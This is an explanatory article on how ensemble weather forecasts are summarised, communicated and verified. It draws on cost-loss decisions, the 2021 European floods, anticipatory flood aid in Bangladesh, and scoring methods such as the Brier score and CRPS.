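Someone deciding whether to salt a road or evacuate a village can't read all 51 runs of ECMWF's ensemble, so forecasters reduce them to a percentage, an average, a few typical outcomes or an index. Mylne (2026), in *Probability forecasts*, notes that ensembles contain more information than single forecasts but are harder to interpret and communicate. Every reduction loses some of that information, and whether the loss matters depends on the reader's decision.

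### Counting members

If 12 of 50 ensemble members forecast more than 25 mm of rain at a place within 24 hours, the probability by simple counting is 24%. ECMWF publishes maps that use colour to show the probability of this event at each point.

If the members are a fair random sample of what could happen, the typical sampling error of the percentage is

√(p(1 − p)/m)

where p is the probability and m the number of members. For 24% and 50 members this is 0.06, or six percentage points. A second ensemble, made in the same way with different random numbers, could easily give 18% or 30%. Cutting the error to three points would take 200 members. A rise from 24% to 28% between the morning and evening forecasts is therefore no reason to change a plan.

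The formula fails when no member contains the event, because it then gives an error of zero. If the true probability is 5.8%, the chance that all 50 members miss the event is 0.942⁵⁰, or about one in 20. An event that happens in none of 50 members may therefore still have a probability near 6%, so reporting "0%" overstates the certainty. A common remedy is to add two imaginary members, one with the event and one without. This raises an estimate of zero to 1 in 52, or 1.9%, but barely changes an estimate of 12 in 50, which goes from 24% to 25%.

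Sampling error doesn't include faults that all the members share. Only a comparison with past outcomes can show whether events given a 24% chance happen about 24% of the time, which forecasters call reliability.

Counting also discards everything about each member except whether it exceeds the threshold. The probability is 24% whether the twelve wet members each have 30 mm or 120 mm, although 30 mm fills gutters and 120 mm can flood cellars. Forecasters can recover much of this detail by counting at several thresholds, for example 25, 50 and 100 mm.

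### What an average hides

Suppose a storm will pass either over a town or well to the south of it. Half the ensemble members predict 40 mm of rain for the town, and the other half predict none. The ensemble mean is 20 mm, which no member predicts. An engineer whose pumps can handle 30 mm might see the mean and think they are sufficient, although the chance of flooding is 50%.

The mean still gives the smallest expected squared error, but few people who have to act on a forecast suffer losses proportional to the squared error. The median is no better here, because a change in two members moves it across the whole range, from zero with 26 dry members to 40 mm with 24.

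Forecasters therefore often sort the members into groups with similar weather and describe each group separately. They choose a quantity and a region, measure how much each pair of members differs, and look for a few groups whose members are close together. The report then gives each group's share of the members and shows one real member from near the group's middle, rather than another average that no run produced. In the example, the spread is 20 mm before grouping and zero within each of the two groups. ECMWF sorts members into at most six groups, based on the large-scale flow over Europe and the North Atlantic.

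Grouping can also hide important differences between runs. If 30 of 50 members have a weak storm, 17 a strong one and three a violent one, a sort into two groups will probably put the three with the 17. The member chosen to represent that group will have a strong storm, so the report will omit the 6% chance of a violent one. Groups based on the flow over a continent may also fail to separate the runs in which a particular valley floods from those in which it doesn't.

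### Risks in several places at once

Counting members separately for each place loses information about which places are affected together. Suppose each of three towns floods in 10 of 50 members, so a map shows 20% for each. The same map is consistent with different chances that at least one town floods. That chance is 20% if the same ten members flood all three towns, and 60% (30 of 50) if a different ten flood each town. If the floods are independent, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

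The chance that all three towns flood together varies even more, from zero to 20%, and is 0.8% if the floods are independent. An emergency service with enough boats for one town needs to know this chance, but can't work it out from the map or from the average number of flooded towns, which is 0.6 in every case.

The same problem arises over time. If each of seven nights has a 10% chance of a damaging frost, the chance of at least one in the week can be anywhere from 10% to 70%. It is 52% if the nights are independent.

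Forecasters can use an ensemble to estimate the chance of flooding across several towns, because each member is a complete forecast in which the weather in one town is consistent with the weather in the next. They only have to ask which outcomes the reader cares about before they count. They can then report the share of members with at least one flood, or with two or more. If they publish only the separate percentages for each town, readers can't work out these joint probabilities.

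### Comparing the forecast with the model's own climate

A probability alone doesn't show whether the forecast is unusual. ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index*, a page of guidance for forecasters, gives the example of a 30% chance of more than 20 mm of rain in six hours in July, which would be ordinary in New Delhi but extreme in Cairo.

The Extreme Forecast Index (EFI), which ECMWF introduced around 2002, compares the day's ensemble with the model's climatology. ECMWF builds this climatology from reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates, and matches it to the place, time of year and lead time. Zsótér, in *Recent developments in extreme weather forecasting*, describes this comparison as an efficient way to summarise an ensemble's information about extreme weather. The comparison also offsets some of the model's errors. If the model always produces too little rain over a mountain range,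 both the forecast and the climatology are too dry, so the EFI can still reveal an exceptional day.

The formula is

EFI = (2/π) ∫ (p − F(p)) / √(p(1 − p)) dp, for p from 0 to 1

Here p runs through the percentiles of the model's climatology, and F(p) is the share of ensemble members that fall below percentile p. If the ensemble matches the climatology, F(p) equals p and the index is zero. The square root gives extra weight to the two ends of the range, where extremes lie.

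The calculation is equivalent to averaging a score for each member. A member at the middle of the climatology scores 0, one at the 90th percentile scores 0.59, one at the 99th percentile scores 0.87, and one at or above the highest value scores 1. Unusually low values get the same scores with a minus sign. In ECMWF's experience, an index between 0.5 and 0.8 generally means that unusual weather is likely, and an index above 0.8 usually means that very unusual or extreme weather is.

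Averaging loses information here too. The index is 0.5 if every member is at about the 85th percentile, which is a confident forecast of a wet day. It is also 0.5 if half the members are at the median and the other half break every record in the climatology, which is a forecast of an even chance of disastrous rain. A member with twice the record rainfall raises the index no more than a member that just equals the record.

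To fill this gap, ECMWF publishes a companion index called the Shift of Tails. It is the distance from the climatology's 99th percentile up to the ensemble's 90th percentile, divided by the distance between the climatology's 90th and 99th percentiles. If the climatology's 90th and 99th percentiles are 20 and 50 mm and the ensemble's 90th percentile is 80 mm, the index is (80 − 50)/(50 − 20), or 1. A positive value means that at least a tenth of the members forecast an extreme event. In the example of two forecasts that share an EFI of 0.5, the Shift of Tails would be negative for the first and positive for the second.

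Neither index is a probability, and neither accounts for the losses the weather would cause. An older ECMWF guide (2015) gives the example of a place where heavy rain has a normal risk of 5% and a forecast probability of 20%. The risk is four times the usual level, but whether to act depends on whether 20% is high enough for the user.

### When a probability is high enough

There is a simple rule for that decision. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L. Someone who protects pays C whatever the weather does. Someone who does nothing loses L with probability p, which costs pL on average. Protecting is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or

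p > C/L

If protection prevents only part of the damage, L is the part it prevents. Readers need a numerical probability to apply the rule. A word such as "likely" helps only if they know which probabilities it covers, as they can for reports by the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science.

Suppose a firm pays $1,000 to salt a town's roads and loses $6,000 if it leaves them unsalted on a freezing night. It should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. At 24%, not salting would cost $1,440 on average, so the firm should salt. At 10%, not salting would cost $600 on average, so it shouldn't. A second firm pays the same to salt but loses only $2,000 if the roads are unsalted on a freezing night, so it should salt only when the chance is above 50%.

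In this example, both firms face the same winter of 100 nights. The chance of freezing is 5% on 50 nights, 20% on 30 nights and 60% on 20 nights, and these probabilities are reliable.

| Policy | Nights salted | Average cost, firm that loses $6,000 | Average cost, firm that loses $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never salt | 0 | $123,000 | $41,000 |
| Salt every night | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Salt if freezing is more likely than not | 20 | $71,000 | $37,000 |
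| Salt if the chance is above 17% | 50 | $65,000 | $55,000 |
| Salt only when it will freeze (perfect forecast) | 20.5 | $20,500 | $20,500 |

No single warning threshold suits both firms. If the weather service published only "frost" or "no frost", it would have to apply one firm's threshold to both. Publishing the probability lets each firm use its own.

Under its best policy, the firm with more to lose salts on 50 nights, and on 32 of them the roads don't freeze, so the salting is a false alarm. Salting is still the right decision on those nights, though an auditor who looked only at the outcomes might call it a mistake.

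*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, a 2026 study, shows that these costs also affect the choice of model. It compared ECMWF's physical and machine-learned systems for cities exposed to natural hazards. In some southern European cities, the physical high-resolution model was better where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, because it predicted more of the events. Avoiding false alarms matters more where protection is expensive, so ranking models by meteorological skill alone can mislead.

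Sampling error complicates the rule. With 50 members, a threshold of one in six falls between eight and nine members. If the true chance of freezing is 24%, about one ensemble in eight will still have freezing in eight members or fewer, and the firm will wrongly leave the roads untreated. The problem is worse when protection costs very little compared with the loss. If it costs a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold is 2%, and an event that appears in no member may well have a probability above that. The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so anyone whom a single loss would ruin should protect at lower probabilities.

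### Whether people decide better with probabilities

Weather services have long worried that the public would misunderstand probabilities or use them as an excuse to do nothing. Roulston and colleagues (2006) tested this by giving people the cost–loss problem in a laboratory, some with information about forecast uncertainty and some without. Those who had the information earned more on average and took less risk.

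Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, ran three experiments in which participants managed a road maintenance company. A conference abstract of the work, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, describes 120 trials in which participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a much larger penalty. Some participants saw only the temperature, while others also saw an estimate of the uncertainty, advice on whether to salt, or both.

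In Joslyn and LeClerc's experiment, participants who saw uncertainty estimates were more likely to salt the roads when they should have, and to hold back when they should have, than those who saw only a temperature. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice with an uncertainty estimate worked best. When the forecasts were made less accurate, participants who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act, and uncertainty estimates reduced this effect.

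False alarms are a likely reason that advice alone didn't help, even though advice based on the cost–loss rule does all the arithmetic for the reader. When the risk is 20%, advice to salt the roads will be followed by a mild night four times out of five. Someone who saw the 20% expects that, but someone who saw only the advice may conclude that the adviser is incompetent.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* by varying how often the advice was a false alarm. The participants were 354 psychology students, and in the experiment, salting the roads cost them $1,000 a day, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed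 the advice or to the quality of their decisions. Adding a probability improved both. A weather service that issues fewer warnings to protect its credibility may therefore gain little and miss some real events. It could instead print the probability next to each warning.

In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) looked for groups that probabilities might harm. People who were better with numbers made better decisions whatever the format, but nearly everyone did better with a probability than without one, and no group did worse.

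The evidence favours giving people the numerical probability, at least for decisions like those in the salting experiments. Participants knew their costs and penalties exactly and faced the same choice dozens of times, whereas a family deciding whether to leave home before a flood knows neither figure and may face the choice only once.

### How people read the hurricane cone

Pictures can mislead in ways that a percentage doesn't. The best-studied example is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws to show where the centre of a storm may go. In the version that most experiments used, forecasters drew circles around the predicted positions for 12 hours ahead, 24 hours ahead, and so on. They sized each circle to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the outline of all the circles.

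This design leaves out the day's ensemble spread. A storm gets a cone of the same width whether the ensemble members nearly all agree on its path or disagree widely. At any given lead time, the storm's centre is also expected to fall outside its circle about a third of the time, and damaging wind and rain reach far beyond the centre.

Many viewers think the widening cone means the storm is growing. In *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, Ruginski and colleagues showed each participant one of five displays of the same forecast: three versions of the cone, a single track with no uncertainty shown, or a set of possible tracks. Participants' judgments about the storm depended on which display they saw.

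The Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia* describes two experiments in which Padilla and colleagues compared the cone with a set of individual tracks. In the first, novices saw one of the displays, marked with the storm's initial size or intensity, and judged what the storm would be like at a hypothetical oil rig. The cone led people to think that the storm would get bigger. Individual tracks avoided this, but when one happened to run straight through the rig, people gave it too much weight, although its exact position was an accident of sampling. A map with many tracks also becomes crowded and hard to read.

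The cone's hard edge leads people to make another mistake, which psychologists call the containment effect. They treat a town just inside the edge as threatened and a town just outside it as safe, even though the two have almost the same risk. Jessica Witt's research group asked people in Colorado and Florida to decide who should evacuate, using either the cone or an animation of moving dots that each follow one possible path. According to FOX Weather's *'Zoomies' could lead to better understanding of hurricane forecasts, study finds*, people who used the dots recognised risk over a much larger area outside the cone. Floridians have far more experience of hurricanes than Coloradans but showed an even stronger containment effect, so experience evidently doesn't prevent the mistake and forecasters have to change the graphic.

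### The floods of July 2021

In mid-July 2021, extreme rain over western Germany and eastern Belgium caused floods that killed 189 people in Germany and 39 in Wallonia, the southern half of Belgium. Magnusson, Simmons and colleagues estimate in *Extreme rain in Germany and Belgium in July 2021* that the worst-affected area received an average of 104 mm in 48 hours, almost twice the previous record in data going back to 1950.

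On 10 July, three days before the heaviest rain began, ECMWF's ensemble forecasts started to show much wetter conditions than normal, with the highest EFI over western Germany. From 11 July, more than half the members were above the 99th percentile of the model's climatology. Mohr, Ehret and colleagues (2023) found in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* that the EFI for the region passed 0.5 on 10 July and 0.8 on 12 July. In the last ensemble before the event, the middle member had about as much rain as the wettest of 1,200 reforecasts for that time of year.

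Forecasters were much less sure what the water would do on the ground. They could predict precise rainfall totals only a few hours ahead. In ECMWF's land model, at most 20–25% of the rain became immediate runoff, which Magnusson and colleagues think was too little for steep valleys with thin soil. At Altenahr, on the small river Ahr, the water rose almost 10 metres in about 12 hours. Mohr and colleagues put the peak flow at around 1,000 cubic metres per second, about four times the official estimate for a once-in-a-century flood. A forecast of "extreme rain in this region" was correct, but residents of Altenahr needed to know how likely the water was to reach their upper floors.

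Warnings also had to pass through many organizations. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) turns weather ensembles into river forecasts. According to an article in Inter Press Service, it sent its first bulletin to national authorities on 10 July and formal notifications to Germany and Belgium the following Monday and Tuesday. These bulletins are for experts and do not go to the public. In Germany, the federal weather service warns of heavy rain, the states forecast floods, and district administrations are mainly responsible for warning residents.

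Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, surveyed 1,315 people in the two worst-hit German states. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 35% had received no warning, as had 29% in Rhineland-Palatinate. Of those who were warned, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% said they didn't know how to protect themselves. The true situation may have been worse, because the online survey recruited mainly through Facebook and so missed most of the very old, who were overrepresented among the dead.

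In Belgium, EFAS warnings reached the federal crisis centre and the Walloon water office. The Brussels Times' *Flood warnings* reports that no dams were opened and nobody was evacuated before the storm, even after the national weather service raised its own alert to orange on 12 July and then to red. A spokesperson for the responsible Walloon minister called the alerts just one of the things officials monitor.

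Luxembourg, where the floods damaged more than 6,500 homes, shows most clearly how a warning rule can keep an ensemble signal from triggering a red alert. *Signals without action* (Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EFI for the country passed 0.5 by 9 July and reached 0.8 by 11 July. But a red rain alert required more than 45 mm in six hours or 80 mm in 24 hours, and officials applied these limits to single forecasts for one weather station, which stayed in the orange range. On 14 July, a station about 12 km from that one measured 105.8 mm, the highest daily total in the country's records.

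Under a limit of this kind, a forecast of 75 mm counts as safe, even though the chance of passing 80 mm might be 40%. This is the policy of salting only if freezing is more likely than not, applied to an event where the possible loss is far greater than the cost of preparing. Luxembourg's rules did not use probabilities, although its weather and water services both had access to ensembles.

EFAS does use ensembles, but it issued formal alerts only for rivers that drain at least 2,000 km², and only if the signal persisted from one forecast to the next. Luxembourg therefore got only an informal notice, at 11:31 UTC on 14 July, less than six hours before the worst of the flooding. By the time the national flood alert went to red that evening, several rivers had overflowed. The government's crisis unit began work at midnight, and no mass alert went to mobile phones. In an article for the University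 of Reading, Da Costa concludes that many warning systems wait for certainty, which forecasts can't provide.

Testing whether acting on such signals is worthwhile over many events, including those that come to nothing, is fairer than judging in hindsight that officials should have acted on 10 July. Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Precipitation Forecasts to Anticipate Floods*, did this with eight years of European forecasts and rainfall, looking for the values of the EFI and the Shift of Tails at which early action would be most worthwhile. Acting on the indices two to three days ahead had high potential economic value across large parts of Europe, but at five days the value had disappeared almost everywhere. The Shift of Tails was generally more useful than the EFI, especially at longer lead times.

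When Busker and colleagues applied their best thresholds to July 2021, the indices gave accurate warnings at least two to three days ahead. On 13 July, one day ahead, the Shift of Tails had highly exceptional values over the Ahr catchment itself. So evacuating villages on the first signal would have been hard to justify, but by 12 July the forecasts were good enough to support serious preparations.

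### Aid released by a forecast

Humanitarian agencies have tried to solve the same problem by agreeing in advance on a forecast, a probability threshold, an amount of money and a list of actions to spend it on. When the forecast passes the threshold, the money goes out without further debate.

Bangladesh has one of the longest-running schemes. *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (Financial Protection Forum, 2025) describes a flood trigger with two stages. Agencies get ready when a global river ensemble shows a chance above 50% that, within ten days, the flow of the Brahmaputra at Bahadurabad will exceed a level it reaches about once in ten years. They release the aid when the national flood centre's forecast of water levels, one to five days ahead, confirms the danger. The second forecast is a single run with no probabilities, so even in this scheme agencies wait for something close to certainty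 before they spend most of the money.

The UN's emergency fund approved the first version in 2020, and the river reached the trigger a few days later. The fund released $5.2 million, mainly for cash payments, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. It then set aside $7.5 million for 2021 and 2022, but no forecast passed the threshold in either year. The fund next paid out in July 2024, releasing $6.2 million, according to Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024). That activation reached 478,140 people, and 1.5 million received warning messages. Agencies had registered 500,000 households beforehand so they could send money by phone.

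The payments can be fast. ReliefWeb reports that the UN fund released $3.4 million within six minutes of the trigger during floods in Nepal. It also quotes a woman in Bangladesh's Sirajganj district who received her money on the day the water rose and took a makeshift raft to the market to buy food. The money helped her, but it came too late for her to use before the flood.

These numbers show that a forecast can release aid on time or nearly on time. Measuring how much damage the aid prevented would require comparing the households that received it with similar households that got no aid or got it later.

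Setting the threshold is the hard part. Under the cost–loss rule, a threshold of 50% is right for measures that cost half as much as the loss they prevent. Checking phone numbers or moving supplies costs much less and could begin at 20%. But a lower threshold means more false alarms, and a fund that can pay out only once a season may have nothing left when a flood does come. The Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* lists what planners have to settle first: the dangerous river level, the forecast's lead time, how probable the event must be, and how often they would then act in vain.

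By 2026, Bangladesh had 24 such mechanisms for eight hazards, with more than $36 million arranged in advance, according to UN Bangladesh's *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (2026). The mechanisms work less well for floods that develop quickly. In late April 2026, the World Food Programme (WFP) and its partners were watching rainfall and river forecasts for a flash flood in the north-east. On 28 April they confirmed that the river at Moulavibazar had reached the trigger, but by then it had passed the danger level and the crops were under water.

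## How probability forecasts are scored and corrected

An agency that releases aid when the chance of a flood passes 50% relies on such floods happening about half the time. A single flood or false alarm can't show whether they do, because one outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. In the training lecture *Ensemble Verification I*, Leutbecher (2024) asks whether a 10% forecast of rain was good if it then rained. The only defensible answer is "I don't know", because rain should follow one such forecast in ten.

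Probability forecasts can be checked over a long run. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance on 100 independent occasions, it should happen about 30 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. If it happens 50 times, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, since a true 30% chance would produce 50 or more events in fewer than one in 10,000 such runs. With only ten forecasts, anywhere from one to five events would be unsurprising.

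The occasions also have to be independent. Leutbecher describes a test sample of 66,000 forecasts, from 30 start dates at 2,200 grid points. But one heatwave covers hundreds of grid points at once, so the sample contains far fewer than 66,000 independent tests.

### Reliability diagrams

To check all the stated probabilities together, forecasters group past forecasts by probability, such as those near 10% and those near 20%. They count how often the event happened in each group and plot that frequency against the stated probability in a reliability diagram. If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie on the diagonal. If the forecasts are overconfident, the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, because events given a high probability happen less often than forecast and events given a low probability happen more often.

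A lesson by MetEd, a US training site for forecasters, includes a diagram for the Canadian ensemble in October 2012. When the ensemble gave a 70% chance of a large pressure anomaly two days ahead, the anomaly occurred about 60% of the time. A user who knows this can treat a 70% forecast as a chance of about 60%, although one month is a short record. ECMWF publishes current diagrams for its own forecasts, and its *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* shows examples with the scores beside them.

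A forecaster who always gives climatology is perfectly reliable but adds nothing new about tomorrow's weather. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them reliable. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive the forecasts are, regardless of the outcome.

### The Brier score and its three parts

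The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

The average can be split into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event occurred when that probability was given. It is zero for a perfectly reliable forecaster. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the event's overall frequency, and it is large if the forecaster can tell risky days from safe ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, and equals the score of someone who always forecasts f.

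Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives an example with six equally common kinds of day. The forecaster states the correct probability on five of them, but on the sixth says 100% when the true chance is 55%.

| Stated probability | Frequency of the event | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from overall frequency (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.0625 |
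| 15% | 15% | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 35% | 35% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 45% | 45% | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 100% | 55% | 0.2025 | 0.0625 |
| Average | 30% | 0.034 (reliability) | 0.029 (resolution) |

The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.210, so the Brier score is 0.034 − 0.029 + 0.210, or 0.215. A forecaster who always gave the climatological probability of 30% would score 0.210. This forecaster can tell the six kinds of day apart but scores worse than climatology because of one overconfident statement.

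Anyone with the record can easily correct this fault by reading "100%" as 55%, which lowers the score to 0.181. Resolution is harder to improve, because relabelling forecasts can't separate risky days from safe ones if the forecaster gave them the same number. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that a similar split exists for a whole family of scores, including for events with more than two possible outcomes.

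Short records make these estimates less accurate. Siegert simulated 100 records of 250 forecasts each. The usual formulas overstated both the reliability and resolution terms by about a tenth on average, and the estimated reliability term typically varied by 0.012 from one record to the next, around a true value of 0.034. In roughly four out of ten records of that length, the simulated forecaster would score better than climatology by luck.

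Forecasters usually report the result as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to a reference forecast's score. With climatology as the reference, the overconfident forecaster has a skill of −2%, and the repaired forecasts have a skill of 14%.

Leutbecher warns that using the test sample's average as the reference can produce fictitious skill. Suppose a test combines a desert where it rains on 5% of days with a coast where it rains on 55%, for a combined frequency of 30%. Someone who always forecasts 5% for the desert and 55% for the coast scores 0.1475, a skill of 30% against the combined average, without distinguishing wet days from dry ones at either place. The fair reference is each place's climatology for the season.

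### Why honesty must give the best expected score

Squaring the differences keeps the score from rewarding false statements. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, considers an event with a true chance of 40% and a score equal to the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who says 40% has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48, but can reduce it to 0.40 by saying that the event won't happen.

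Under the Brier score, saying 40% has an expected penalty of 0.24 and saying 0% still has one of 0.40. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot control the first term, and the second is zero only if q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if no statement has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one.

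Some scores that look sensible fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery point to one that meteorologists proposed in 1999, which rewards a forecast for the probability it placed close to the observed value. A forecaster who thinks 10 °C is the most likely temperature, but is quite unsure, can expect a better score by claiming to be nearly certain of 10 °C.

Proper scores can differ in how they treat false certainty. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event occurs after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. If it occurs after a forecast of 0%, the Brier penalty is only 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite. A forecaster who reports 0% whenever no ensemble member contains the event will therefore see little sign of the mistake in their Brier score.

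### Scoring a whole ensemble

The Brier score applies only to yes-or-no events, such as whether more than 25 mm of rain falls. For a quantity such as the amount of rain, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* calls the score vital but still unintuitive for many users.

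Suppose three ensemble members forecast 2, 4 and 6 mm of rain, and 5 mm falls. The forecast probability that rainfall is at or below a given threshold is the share of members that forecast that amount or less.

| Thresholds | Forecast probability of staying below | Did it stay below? | Brier score | Score × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 mm | 1/3 | No | 1/9 | 0.22 |
| 4 to 5 mm | 2/3 | No | 4/9 | 0.44 |
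| 5 to 6 mm | 2/3 | Yes | 1/9 | 0.11 |

Outside this range the members and the outcome agree, so the CRPS is 0.78 mm. The score has the same unit as the rainfall, and for a single forecast it equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasters can therefore compare one run directly with an ensemble.

A shortcut that gives the same answer is to subtract half the average distance between members from the average distance between the members and the outcome. The distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The nine ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, have an average distance of 1.78. Half of that is 0.89, and 1.67 − 0.89 is 0.78.

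Pairing members with themselves makes an ensemble seem narrower than the distribution it came from, especially if the ensemble is small. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, notes that the ordinary CRPS therefore rewards overconfident ensembles. The fair version leaves out the self-pairs, which makes the average distance between members 2.67 and the score 1.67 − 1.33, or 0.33. On average, this version gives the score the ensemble would get with unlimited members, so forecasters can use it to compare an ensemble of ten with one of fifty.

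Forecasts with different strengths and faults can all get a good continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Leutbecher (2024) warns in *Ensemble Verification II* that reducing a probability distribution to one number can mislead, so forecasters also check the spread of the ensemble members directly.

### Checking the spread

If an ensemble is reliable, the real outcome behaves like one more member. Fifty members, sorted from lowest to highest, leave 51 equally likely places for the outcome: below all of them, between any two neighbours, or above all of them. The outcome should therefore fall outside the members' range in 2 of 51 cases, or about 4% of the time.

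A rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the ranked ensemble members, and it should be flat. A U shape means that the outcome falls outside the ensemble's range too often, usually because the members are too close together. A hump in the middle means they are too far apart, and a slope means they are generally too high or too low. A flat histogram does not prove that the ensemble is reliable, since one that is too narrow in winter and too wide in summer can produce a nearly flat histogram over the year.

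Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, plotted rank histograms of wind speed forecasts for autumn 2025 at 9,246 weather stations. The histograms for both ECMWF ensembles, the physical one and the machine-learned AIFS ENS, were strongly U-shaped, but less so at longer lead times. Part of the U shape comes from comparing forecasts for grid boxes with measurements at single stations.

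Another check compares the spread with the error of the ensemble average. By Leith's formula, a reliable ensemble of 50 members with a spread of 2 °C should have a typical error of 2 × √(1 + 1/50), or 2.02 °C. With ten members, the error should be 2.10 °C.

This comparison also works only over many forecasts. With a spread of 2 °C and a bell-shaped distribution, the error will be below 1 °C more than a third of the time, so a small error on an uncertain day doesn't mean the spread was wrong. Here too, averages can hide faults that cancel out. When Haiden and colleagues assessed ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade, they looked separately at the regions where storms usually travel and found that the upgrade had reduced the excess spread there by 10%.

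### Why small ensembles look unreliable

A perfectly reliable ensemble with few members can look severely overconfident on a reliability diagram. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% on half of all days and 40% on the other half, and each of ten members independently has the day's true chance of rain. When six members have rain, the forecast is 60%. Nearly all of these forecasts fall on 40% days when chance produced too many wet members, so it rains after only about 39% of them.

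The expected slope of the line is the variance of the true chances divided by the variance of the stated chances. In this example, the true chances have a variance of 0.01, and sampling ten members adds 0.02 to the variance of the stated chances, so the expected slope is one third instead of one. With 100 members, it would be 0.83.

Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, found this effect in ECMWF's temperature forecasts four weeks ahead. They divided temperatures into a cold, a middle and a warm third, and used ten members to forecast the chance of each. The slope was 0.128 for the middle third and 0.592 for the warm third. These are almost the same as the slopes of 0.128 and 0.586 that they calculated, from the members alone, for a perfectly reliable ten-member ensemble, so slopes this low don't by themselves show that a system is poor.

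The model is therefore not at fault, but users should still not take the percentages at face value. For the middle third, 90% of the ten-member forecasts gave probabilities between 10% and 60%, while the corresponding outcome frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. In a small test with 100 members, the forecasts ranged from 19% to 41% and the frequencies from 23% to 36%. The larger ensemble's probabilities were less extreme but more informative.

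Small ensembles also make real faults harder to detect, because both flawed and perfect systems produce flattened lines. A tester should therefore compare the line's slope with the slope expected from a perfect system with the same number of members, rather than with the diagonal.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

People tend to ask about forecasts after a disaster, but scoring only the forecasts that preceded disasters can reward exaggerating the risk. Suppose a river has a 2% chance of flooding on each of 1,000 occasions, and it floods on 20 of them. One forecaster says 2% every time and another says 100%. On the 20 floods alone, the forecaster who said 100% has a perfect Brier score of 0, and the one who said 2% scores 0.96. Over all 1,000 occasions, the forecaster who said 2% scores about 0.02, and the one who said 100% scores 0.98.

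Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that the problem also affects less absurd forecasts. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, where only a third of the variance was predictable. An ideal forecaster made full use of the predictable part. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against the ideal forecaster's 0.96.

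Exaggerated forecasts can score better when only extreme outcomes are checked, because even an ideal forecast is usually less extreme than an extreme outcome that was mostly unpredictable. If outcomes are highly predictable, the ideal forecast scores better on the extremes too. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in retail, where managers ask about the demand forecast only on days when strawberries sell out by noon.

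Forecasters have a strong reason to exaggerate risks if they expect a trial after a missed disaster and no penalty for a false alarm. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeals court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years, which Italy's Supreme Court upheld in 2015.

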